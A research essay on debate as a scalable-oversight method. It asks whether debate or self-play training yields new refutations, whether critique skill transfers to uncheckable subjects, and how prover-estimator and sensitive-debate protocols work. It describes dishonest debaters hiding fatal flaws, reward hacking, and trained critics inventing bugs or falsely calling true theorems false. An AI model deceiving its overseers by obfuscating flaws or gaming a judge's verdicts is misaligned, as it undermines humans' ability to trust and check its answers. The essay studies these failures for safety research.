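Even when a problem's answer is known, a refutation of a flawed solution can be new. Alice's flawed solution about the cubic equation was probably new, so Bob's objection to it probably was too. Debate training must produce thousands of refutations that are new in this weak sense. No one has measured whether it has ever produced one that the original model would almost never have written.

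Researchers who have saved their transcripts could, with fairly little work, begin to test whether training let Bob raise objections that the original model could not. They could take correct critiques from late in training, give the original model the same solutions, and sample 10,000 critiques of each. This would repeat for critics the comparison that Yue and colleagues made for solvers. If the original model made nearly all the same points at least once, training had mostly helped Bob raise objections in fewer attempts that he could already make. Experts could then concentrate on the few points that the original model never made.

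### An experiment that would measure novelty

A proper test would need false claims whose refutations the experimenters know but have never published. Mathematics is a good place to start, because a program can recognise a valid counterexample even if it differs from the one the experimenters had in mind. The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Collect about 100 false conjectures with private counterexamples that are short enough to state in a debate.
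2. Sample a million critiques of each conjecture from the model before debate training, and keep the conjectures for which it never produces a valid counterexample.
3. Show the judge the private counterexamples alongside spurious ones, and keep the conjectures where it usually accepts the true ones and rejects the others.
4. Train one copy of the model on the judge's verdicts in debates about some of these conjectures, and another on a program's check of each counterexample.
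5. Give an untrained copy the same number of attempts as each trained copy.
6. Have the program record every valid counterexample from all three copies, without revealing its results to the copy that learns from verdicts.
7. Test all three copies on the conjectures that were not used in training.

The untrained copy is necessary because a refutation that never appeared in a million attempts could still appear in the next million. If the untrained copy refuted 4 of 50 conjectures and the debate-trained copy refuted 15, luck probably wouldn't explain the difference. If only the copy trained on the program's checks did better than the untrained copy, the verdict reward would be the likely problem. If neither trained copy did better, the problem would more likely be the model's exploration.

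This would mostly test new instances and combinations of steps that people have already written. To test a new concept, researchers could remove one idea from a body of text, such as Cantor's method of building a number that a list leaves out, and pretrain a small model on the rest. They would also have to remove related arguments, since proofs in logic and computer science use the same method. A second model trained on the full text would show whether a model of that size can use the idea at all.

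The researchers could then hold debates about lists of decimals with two judges, one that had learned Cantor's method and one trained on the same filtered text as the debaters. If Bob recovered the method only with the first judge, its verdicts might have guided him to what it had already learned. If he recovered it with the second judge, that would be much stronger evidence that self-play can produce a refutation missing from human text.

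## Whether skill at refuting transfers to subjects that cannot be checked

Developers could train Bob to find flaws in mathematics and programming, where a program can confirm each refutation, and then use him without further training on questions that no program can check, such as whether a research plan will work. This would avoid rewarding him for a judge's mistakes, but he would be useful on those questions only if his skill carried over.

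### What would have to carry over

The proposal depends on three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| What has to transfer | What it would look like | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Habits of checking | Bob tests extreme cases and looks for hidden assumptions in a new subject | He finds more real flaws there, and neater or longer answers do not explain the gain |
| Finding new refutations | Bob makes a correct argument there that no text contains | The untrained model almost never makes the argument, and experts cannot find it in the literature |
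| Honesty about flaws | Bob admits it when he finds nothing wrong | He faces both true and false claims, and experimenters count the flaws he invents |

A debater could learn to check more carefully and still find only familiar flaws. It could also find more real flaws while inventing flaws more often, which a test that used only false claims would not show.

### Self-play on games and programs

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very small version of poker) and a negotiation game. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. The rules decided the winner, who received 1 while the loser received −1. Because moving first can be an advantage, training used

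*A = R − b,*

where R is the player's result and b is a running average of results for that role in that game. Without this correction, the models soon stopped writing out their reasoning.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model set and solve its own programming tasks. It had to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fitted some examples, and Python checked the answers. Finding an input is close to refuting a claim about a program, since a single input can show that the program does something its author ruled out.

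The model also received a reward for setting useful tasks. If it solved a task in a share *s* of its attempts, the reward for setting that task was 1 − *s*, except that a task it never solved earned nothing. A task solved once in eight attempts therefore earned 0.875. This encourages hard tasks, but only ones the model can already sometimes solve.

Both methods improved results on problems unlike those used in training. The SPIRAL scores are averages over eight mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks, and the Absolute Zero scores are averages over mathematics benchmarks.

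| Training | Starting model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| SPIRAL | Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| SPIRAL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| SPIRAL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 23.9 | 39.1 |
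| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters | 20.2 | 43.0 |

Other training methods produced smaller gains. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its score only to 39.7. Zhao and colleagues report that models other researchers had trained on human-selected programming problems improved by an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions to find habits that appeared in both. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of solutions. The models calculated expected values in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of solutions. These results are roughly what we would expect if habits of checking transferred, but the labels do not show whether a habit led to the right answer.

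### How much of the gain is new ability

Some of the improvement probably comes from following instructions better. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5 percent of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a program choosing random moves won 24.5 percent. The model may have done worse than random play because it often failed to state a legal move. An ordinary instruction-tuned model that had not trained on the games averaged 57.6 percent across six games, almost as much as the 59.5 percent for the model trained on all three training games. The two models in the table that had already received further training also gained the least.

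The Absolute Zero results call for similar caution because the 7-billion-parameter coder scored 39.1 in mathematics, compared with 37.0 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. Self-play may have brought out ability that other training also brings out, though it notably did so with programming tasks the model generated itself.

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compared two Absolute Zero models with their base models. The trained models did better with few attempts but worse with many, a pattern also reported in the wider dispute over reinforcement learning, although the difference with many attempts was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues argue that self-play cannot reach solutions that have zero probability under the base model, and they found no sign that it had made very rare solutions common.

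Neither project tested whether a model could find a refutation no human had written. Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker are so small that their best strategies have been known for decades, and people had already solved the benchmark problems. These experiments moderately support the claim about habits but give very little support to the claim about new refutations.

### Critics trained to find errors

Work on training critics began with subjects where people still had to judge the result. According to *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024), Saunders and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models to write critiques that helped people find flaws in summaries.

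OpenAI's CriticGPT is closer to the transfer proposal. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained critics to point out problems in code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though most of those tasks did not involve code.

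This is evidence that a critic trained on code can be useful elsewhere. But we can't tell from the number of errors found how much the training on code contributed, because a general language model can find some errors without it. The reward also came from human preferences, so it was not fully grounded. The critics also invented some bugs. Teams of people and critics invented fewer than the critics alone and caught about as many real ones, so the human reviewers were still filtering out false objections.

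*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes a critic that earns a reward when its advice helps another model complete a task. On self-contained mathematics problems, the critic can learn to write out the whole solution for the other model to copy. The reward depends on real results, but it teaches the critic to solve the problem without explaining what was wrong with the first attempt. A debater trained this way might have little to offer in a subject where it could not work out the answer itself.

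When no checker exists, researchers usually go back to using a judge. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a judge assesses whether each critique identifies a real weakness, whether the writer acts on it and whether the text improves. These criteria are sensible, but the critic is again learning from a judge's verdicts.

### Counterexamples and honesty

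Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a model on a task very close to Bob's. They took university-level theorems and removed one condition from each. For example, every prime greater than 2 is odd, but without "greater than 2" the claim is false, because 2 is prime and even. They kept 4,707 false claims for which a stronger model had written a working checker in Python. Each checker tests whether a proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions and makes the conclusion false.

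They first had Qwen3-4B imitate 1,000 correct counterexamples, then trained it by reinforcement learning with the checkers. Imitation raised its first-attempt success on new false claims from 30 percent to 35 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 50 percent. With eight attempts, success was 49 percent before training, 64 percent after imitation and at most 68 percent after reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore widened the range of claims the model could refute, and reinforcement learning mostly helped it succeed on the first attempt.

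The results on true theorems matter more for honesty. Zouak and colleagues gave the model 347 true theorems in the same prompt style as in training. It identified 27 percent as true before training and none after imitation training, having learned to produce a counterexample whether or not one existed. When asked directly whether each theorem was true, the trained model called 70 percent false, while the original model usually ran out of space before answering.

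Reinforcement learning partly repaired this, but the result depended on the reward. One version gave partial credit for meeting some of the conditions, so a failed counterexample could earn up to 0.35, while admitting defeat earned −0.20. The other gave no partial credit, so failing and admitting defeat both earned 0. Across four runs, models trained with the two rewards were about equally good at refuting false claims. With the training prompt, however, the model recognised 33 percent of true theorems after training with partial credit and 66 percent after training without it. When the question was simply "true or false", the figures were 71 and 75 percent, too close to show a reliable difference.

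Even the simpler reward was flawed, because its formula gave full credit to any object that made the conclusion false, including one that also violated a remaining condition. About 9 percent of the model's test answers did both. A grounded reward removes the judge's opinion, but developers still have to define a valid refutation correctly.

The training also improved the model's accuracy on other mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, accuracy rose from 83 to 88 percent. On MATH-500, a harder set, it rose from 13 to 65 percent, but imitation alone had already raised it to 55 percent, largely by teaching the model the required answer format. All of these tests were in mathematics, so they do not show whether the model would be honest about flaws in biology.

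A simple calculation shows why honesty might not carry over. Suppose Bob earns 1 for a valid refutation, loses *c* for a spurious one and earns 0 for conceding. If *q* is the chance that his objection will succeed, he should object when

*q > c / (1 + c).*

With *c* at 3, Bob should object only if he is more than 75 percent sure that the objection will succeed. In mathematics, an objection succeeds if it is valid, so this rule makes Bob honest, but in a debate about a research plan, it succeeds if the judge accepts it. Bob might have learned to state only real flaws or to say whatever is likely to succeed. Either lesson would produce the same behavior in mathematics, so training there would give developers little reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

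### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers might not need skill at refuting to transfer from one subject to another. In biology, for instance, they could train Bob on errors that experts can quickly confirm and hope that he learns to find subtler ones.

There is some evidence for this in mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition problems from the MATH collection. Its average score on AIME, which is harder, rose from 7.7 to 14.3 percent, though it still failed most of the problems. In the earlier experiment by Cai and colleagues, models that moved through stages of difficulty also improved on problems they had previously failed, but they had help from a stronger teacher.

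For critics, the closest evidence comes from *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), which compares two critics that predict whether a model's solution will succeed. One generates text as part of its assessment, and the other outputs only a score. After training on mathematics, the critic that generates text had the smaller prediction error, and its advantage grew on less familiar problems. On AIME problems from 2024, its error was less than half the other critic's.

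Such a critic could help Bob decide which claims deserve more scrutiny. But it can correctly predict that a solution will fail without explaining what is wrong, and a refutation requires that explanation. The hard problems in these tests also had known solutions, and practice on familiar problems may do little to teach a new concept such as Cantor's method.

### From checkable subjects to open-ended ones

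Skill does not transfer equally well in every direction, even between checkable subjects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports on models trained in one of four areas (mathematics, programming, general questions and database queries) and tested in the other three. The trained models beat the base model in nine of the twelve combinations of training and test area. Training on mathematics helped in every other area, but training on database queries lowered mathematics scores by 4 points.

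Some gains do not transfer even to other tests in the same subject. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models trained with GRPO improved on the programming problems they trained on but not on unfamiliar programming benchmarks. Gains transferred better when models learned mainly from failed programs. A likely reason is that a program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a set of tests may be wrong too. If so, developers training Bob should be more careful about what they reward than about what they penalise.

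Yin and colleagues tested most directly whether training on checkable questions transfers to open-ended ones. They changed only the prompts and the reward, keeping the training method and the number of prompts fixed. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares answers to everyday requests, the base model won 4.3 percent of comparisons. Training it on mathematics with an automatic checker raised this to 29.9 percent, while training it instead on chat prompts with a reward model, which predicts human preferences, raised it to 61.2 percent. Another model, which had learned from 46 times as many checkable questions, reached only 30.3 percent, so more training of that kind did not seem to close the gap.

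The chat-trained model also scored 79.2 percent on a mathematics test, close to the 79.8 percent for the model trained on mathematics. In an error analysis, both models made fewer reasoning mistakes, so better formatting does not explain most of that gain. This counts against the view that only a grounded reward can improve reasoning. However, ordinary mathematics problems have many good written solutions, and a reward model that has learned what those look like may be much less useful for judging an unfamiliar refutation.

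AlpacaEval also measures a judge's preference, which is a poor substitute for truth. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, gave model judges 150 comparisons designed to expose a bias towards length, formatting or tone. GPT-5.1 chose correctly 54 percent of the time, close to chance, and 75 percent when it had a written list of criteria. With criteria, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 36 to 75 percent. But someone has to write the criteria first, and a judge who follows them may give no credit to an objection that nobody expected.

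### Subjects differ in what counts as a flaw

A single counterexample refutes a claim about all whole numbers, so a debater trained on mathematics might treat every exception as decisive. It might wrongly argue that a single patient who gets worse refutes the claim that a drug usually helps, and a judge might find this persuasive because the exception is real.

An argument can also be flawed because of what it leaves out. A proof contains the steps it needs, so Bob can look for a bad one. But a report on a new teaching method may describe every measurement correctly and omit that the best teachers volunteered to try it. To find that flaw, Bob has to know how schools choose teachers for trials, which practice with proofs would not teach him. Such practice might teach him the useful habit of asking how the groups were chosen, but asking alone does not refute the report.

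Buhl and colleagues worry that success at judging mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, and success at refuting may not either. They would keep training the system after deployment with debates about its actual work, so their safety case does not rely on Bob's skill carrying over unaided. The continued training would give Bob practice in the right subject, but the reward would again be a judge's verdict.

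### Testing with answers that arrive later

Experimenters need known answers to measure transfer, just as they do to detect reward hacking. In a subject without known answers, they can measure only whether people or models find Bob convincing.

Experimenters could get closer by collecting claims from completed but unpublished experiments, some of which had failed, and hiding the results from the debaters and judges until the end. Bob, trained only on mathematics and programming, would attack or accept each claim. An untrained copy would do the same with the same prompts and time limit. The experimenters could then check both sets of answers against the results to see whether training had made Bob better at telling good claims from bad ones.

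This would need many claims. If the trained copy were right 60 percent of the time and the untrained one 50 percent, the standard error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points with 100 claims each, so luck could easily explain the gap. With 400 claims each, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, and luck would be an unlikely explanation.

The results, like any known answer, would not show whether Bob's reasons were correct. If he blamed a contaminated sample, someone could test that by repeating the experiment with a clean one. That would be expensive, but the claim about new refutations requires this kind of evidence.

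Developers could also wait for new experimental results and use them as rewards, which would make a slow-to-check subject checkable. But training takes a lot of practice. Liu and colleagues used 51,200 samples, in 400 training steps of 128 samples each. A laboratory that completed 500 experiments a year would need about a century to provide as many results.

A trained critic could help researchers get more from a limited number of experiments. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) uses a critic of machine-learning ideas to guide another model's training. A 9-billion-parameter model averaged 18.8 across several areas before training, 19.6 after training in which experiments checked every idea, and 25.2 after training that involved the critic. Rewards from the critic alone also remained useful on a graph-generation task. Machine learning is a favourable case because researchers can run many experiments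 quickly and notice if the critic starts to go wrong.

Subjects where answers become known late may still differ from those where they never become known. Developers could test Bob in subjects progressively less like mathematics, such as physics, then biology, then economics, to see how his advantage over the untrained copy changes. If it disappeared by biology, they would have little reason to trust him on immigration policy. If it lasted through economics, they would have some reason, but they would still be extrapolating to questions on which nobody could ever show he was wrong.

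## Debate rules that do not require the flaw to be found

The rules of a debate might keep Alice from winning with a false answer even if Bob never refutes it. Researchers have designed such rules for a related problem, in which Bob knows that Alice is wrong but can't find her mistake.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They chose judges who reasoned well but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Structured rounds stopped the debaters from evading questions, and cross-examination stopped them from changing what a statement meant. But a dishonest debater could still build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not find. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying.

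The finding was informal, and they had not systematically checked whether other experts could spot the errors. Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), said her honest debaters may have used poor tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

Debaters can be certain that an argument has a flaw without knowing where it is. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number, is prime. A quick test shows that it is not. Alice argues that the smaller of two prime factors cannot lie below some number X and cannot lie above it. At least one of these statements is false, but if Bob could reliably tell which, he could factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

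Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false claim, F. Alice picks another claim, A, that has about a 50 percent chance of being true. She then makes two statements: A is true, and if A is true, so is F. The first is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, because F is false. Bob knows that exactly one is wrong, but not which. Alice defends each statement in the same way, which gives four statements, still with only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and each has about a 0.1 percent chance of being the false one.

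Bob can honestly say only that each statement has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. A judge who checks a few statements will very probably find no mistakes in either argument. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments, they found that the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a leaf claim to favour the honest side, and they thought this was probably unreasonable.

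*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives rules under which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. However, these rules cover fewer problems, because the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to judge how likely they are to be true. The debate proceeds as follows:

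1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then lists subclaims that would settle the claim.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A computer draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and works out whether the claim would be true. This checks whether his new estimates are consistent with his earlier one.
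5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

In each round, Alice's payoff is

*r<sup>k</sup> × s × (outcome − p).*

Here p is Bob's probability for the current claim, and the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. The value of s is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The number k counts down, reaching 0 in the last round, and r is less than 1, so later rounds count for more. Alice also receives an opening reward of r<sup>d+1</sup> if a random draw from Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer, where d is the number of times she splits a claim. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

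Suppose Alice claims that most of nine studies support a drug. She counts six that support it, and everyone agrees that the other three do not. If her claim is false, at least two of her six are unsound. With one split and r set to 1/3, the opening payment is at most 1/9, or about 0.111. The table shows her average payoffs.

| Situation | Opening payment | Consistency check | Judge's decision | Total |
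|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, Bob says 100% | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Claim true, Bob says 40% and doubts the studies to match | 0.044 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.244 |
| Claim true, Bob says 40% but then accepts all six studies | 0.044 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.244 |
| Claim false, Bob says 0% and gives each of the six studies a 67% chance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the claim is true, Bob only hurts himself by doubting it. To justify an estimate of 40 percent, he has to assume a 60 percent chance that two of the six studies are unsound. This gives each study an 80 percent chance of being sound, so Alice gains 0.2 when the judge confirms one.

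When the claim is false, Bob doesn't need to know which two studies are unsound. If Alice says his 67 percent is too low for a study she picks blindly, she gains 1/3 two thirds of the time and loses 2/3 the rest of the time, for an average of zero. Hiding the flaw therefore earns her less than an honest answer.

### The theorem and its conditions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of changing. In the drug example, making two randomly chosen studies out of the six unsound always changes the conclusion, while each study has only a 1/3 chance of being affected, so ρ is 3. The protocol sets r to 1/ρ. If a conclusion needs all of 20 subclaims to be true, making a randomly chosen one false always changes it, while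 each has only a 1/20 chance of being affected, so ρ is 20.

The theorem has two parts:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever Alice does, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average payoff to *a*/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η, where *a* is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small margin.

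In the drug example, an honest Alice can secure 0.111 per question. An Alice who is right on 70 percent of such questions can earn at most 0.078 plus the margin. This limit holds even if her arguments are unstable, so a dishonest Alice can't avoid it by making her argument less stable.

Bob can make η smaller by using more computation. The required amount grows in proportion to

*q × 2<sup>3q</sup> × n × d² / η²,*

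where q is the number of subclaims in each round and n is the length of the question. Bob may consult Alice's strategy at every step of his computation, so the formula describes how much more work he needs than she does. Halving η quadruples the amount. The factor q × 2<sup>3q</sup> is 128 for two subclaims but about 1.2 billion for nine, because Bob has to consider every combination. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that q is small and fixed.

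The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

### An estimator with no reason to doubt

If two of the six studies share a flaw in method that nobody has ever described, Bob doesn't have to describe it, but he does have to doubt the studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest getting a language model's estimates by sampling its answer several times or by reading the probabilities it gives to the answer's words. If every author in the model's training data treats the method as sound, both approaches will probably give an estimate near 100 percent. Alice can then collect the full opening payment, say that Bob's estimates are about right, and earn as much as she would for a true claim.

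Doubting a sound study would not help Bob. If he gives it 0 percent and Alice knows it is sound, she can take it to the judge and gain 1.

The reward could teach Bob which studies to doubt if the judge can recognise the flaw when shown a study. Suppose Bob is certain about all six, and Alice picks one at random and says his estimate for it is too high. She gains 1 a third of the time and loses nothing otherwise. Training would encourage her to keep making this bet and push Bob to lower his estimates, even if neither could explain what was wrong with the studies. This is an advantage over ordinary debate, where Bob has to make the argument before training can reward it.

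But if the judge has also learned that the method is sound, Bob loses no reward by being confident. He would lose reward by expressing doubt, because Alice would gain 1/3 each time he gave a study 67 percent and the judge accepted it. The verdict reward would then train him to be confidently wrong.

The theorem does not protect against this because it guarantees only that a suitably doubtful Bob exists, not that training will find him. The proof constructs his strategy by starting with equal probabilities for every combination of answers and adjusting them whenever Alice could distinguish them from the truth. Each adjustment requires the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the procedure "cannot be run", since finding those answers would take exponential computation. In training, Bob would have to learn from the judge's decisions instead.

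They also show that if Alice can commit to a strategy and Bob can then adapt to it, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly at equilibrium. To let Bob adapt, they recommend giving him several training updates for each of Alice's. But training that starts from human text may never reach that equilibrium, so developers would still need exploration guarantees.

The proof also assumes that the judge decides leaf claims correctly. When a commenter on the 2025 post asked about systematic human bias, Irving replied that it could make the outcome unsafe regardless of whether debate training works. He also said that Bob needs to know what Alice knows, or she could hide flaws from him. Giving them the same weights helps with that, but not with flaws that neither of them knows about.

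Finally, the guarantee is an average over many questions. Suppose Bob learns from the judge that one in twenty claims of a certain kind is false, but neither he nor Alice can tell which. He can reasonably give each claim a 95 percent chance of being true. Alice's average opening payment on the false one is then 0.106, only slightly less than 0.111. Even at equilibrium, the theorem allows Alice to be wrong on a small share of questions, and those could be the ones whose refutations no one has written.

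### Choosing subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer protocol that depends much less on what Bob believes. Alice says which of her subclaims are true, and Bob checks whether ρ, the argument's sensitivity to mistakes, is above a fixed limit. If it is, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that depend only on how the argument fits together. They repeat this until the judge decides a leaf claim.

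In the drug example, Bob would pick one of the six studies. If Alice's claim is false, at least two are unsound, so he has at least a one in three chance of picking one. Ten debates would catch her at least 98 percent of the time. If she splits her claim d times, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. Li and colleagues describe a similar vote among 99 papers, where Alice says two thirds support her. In that case ρ is about 4. With five such levels, about 3,100 debates would give a 95 percent chance of catching a false claim, even though the full argument would contain about 9.5 billion leaf claims.

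Bob can do all this without any opinion about the studies, so his human-text prior can't bias him against picking the unsound ones. If he happens to pick the right study, the judge might discover a flaw nobody had thought of. The guarantee also applies to each question separately, and Bob doesn't need to adapt to Alice.

The judge must still recognise the false leaf claim. In 1860, Alice could have argued that all the decimals between 0 and 1 can be listed because any two infinite collections can be paired off. Bob could easily have picked the claim about infinite collections, but a judge of the time might well have accepted it. The judge must also see whether the subclaims, if true, establish the main claim. If each subclaim only states that a study reported an improvement, all six could be true even though the studies measured the wrong thing, and Bob would have no false leaf claim to find.

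Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about leaf claims only by asking the judge. If every possible argument for a claim is sensitive, finding a false leaf claim takes on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> questions. With ρ = 20 and d = 6 levels, ρ<sup>d</sup> is 64 million. A Bob who knew the refutation could go straight to the false claim, so when an argument depends on every step, choosing at random is a poor substitute for knowing the refutation.

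### Rewarding an admission of ignorance

An older remedy, from the 2018 proposal, is to reward justified admissions of ignorance. In the vacation debate, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To beat this answer, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that none of Alaska's advantages calls into question.

Sometimes a debater can prove that a question is too hard to settle. Suppose the debaters disagree about who would win a board game, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice says that this is too few to settle the question. Bob then tries to win quickly while Alice tries to delay him. Bob shows that the question can be settled if he wins within 100 moves; otherwise, Alice has shown that it can't be settled within that limit.

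Doubt about a false claim is much harder to justify when no one knows what is wrong with the claim. Bob could say that people have often been mistaken about similar claims, but this would count equally against similar claims that are true. So when no one has written the refutation, Bob can't show why Alice should have admitted ignorance, and developers would find it hard to notice that she should have.

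Debaters could admit partial ignorance by giving probabilities. Barnes and Christiano noticed a problem with declaring the debater whose probability is closer to the truth the winner. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and one debater says 98 percent while the other says 99.99 percent. The overconfident debater will win 98 percent of the time. They therefore scored debaters with a rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. With a logarithmic score, the overconfident debater scores 0.02 higher than the honest one when the claim is true and 5.3 lower when it is false, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

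This works only if the judge eventually recognises the false claims. If everyone believes them, the more confident debater will always score higher, and a judge that commits to an answer first will probably commit to the same false belief.

### The cost in unanswered questions

Stability rules and rewards for admitting ignorance both reduce false answers partly by leaving more questions unanswered. Buhl and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate returns no answer when there is no stable argument for one, and that the method would not be very useful if this happened for a large share of the relevant questions.

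Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 20 necessary steps. Bob can say that her claim is certainly false because one unknown step is wrong, and give each step a 95 percent chance of being right. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains only 0.05 when the judge confirms a step. That is less than half of the 0.111 she could have secured with a stable argument under the settings of the drug example. If Li and colleagues' rules had the same limit on ρ, she would lose immediately.

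Barnes objected that prover-estimator debate rules out proofs and other arguments that depend on every step, and that it does not solve the examples in her original post. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use their protocol for empirical ones. This would help where a formal proof is possible, but a long argument about a research plan may also depend on every step.

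It is unclear how many questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that one exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the leaf claims, but a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. In the comments on their post, Jacob Pfau proposed testing this with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters but not the judge would see the proof. He pointed out that it is unclear what would count as independent evidence in that case.

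Leaving questions unanswered can be worthwhile. Suppose ordinary debate answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, while debate under stricter rules answers 60 and gets one wrong. The stricter rules lose 31 correct answers and avoid nine mistakes, so they are better if the harm from one mistake outweighs the benefit of about 3.4 correct answers. This assumes the stricter rules remove most mistakes, but they may remove few of the wrong answers that everyone involved believes.

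The drawback may be greatest for new ideas. When Cantor first proved that the decimals can't be listed, his proof was probably the only argument for that conclusion, and it would have failed if any step had failed. A familiar false belief may have many sources behind it, even if they all repeat one assumption. If the judge treated those sources as independent, the false belief would look stable, unlike Cantor's argument. Alice could then lose by giving the proof that refutes the false belief, when she could have won by repeating the belief.
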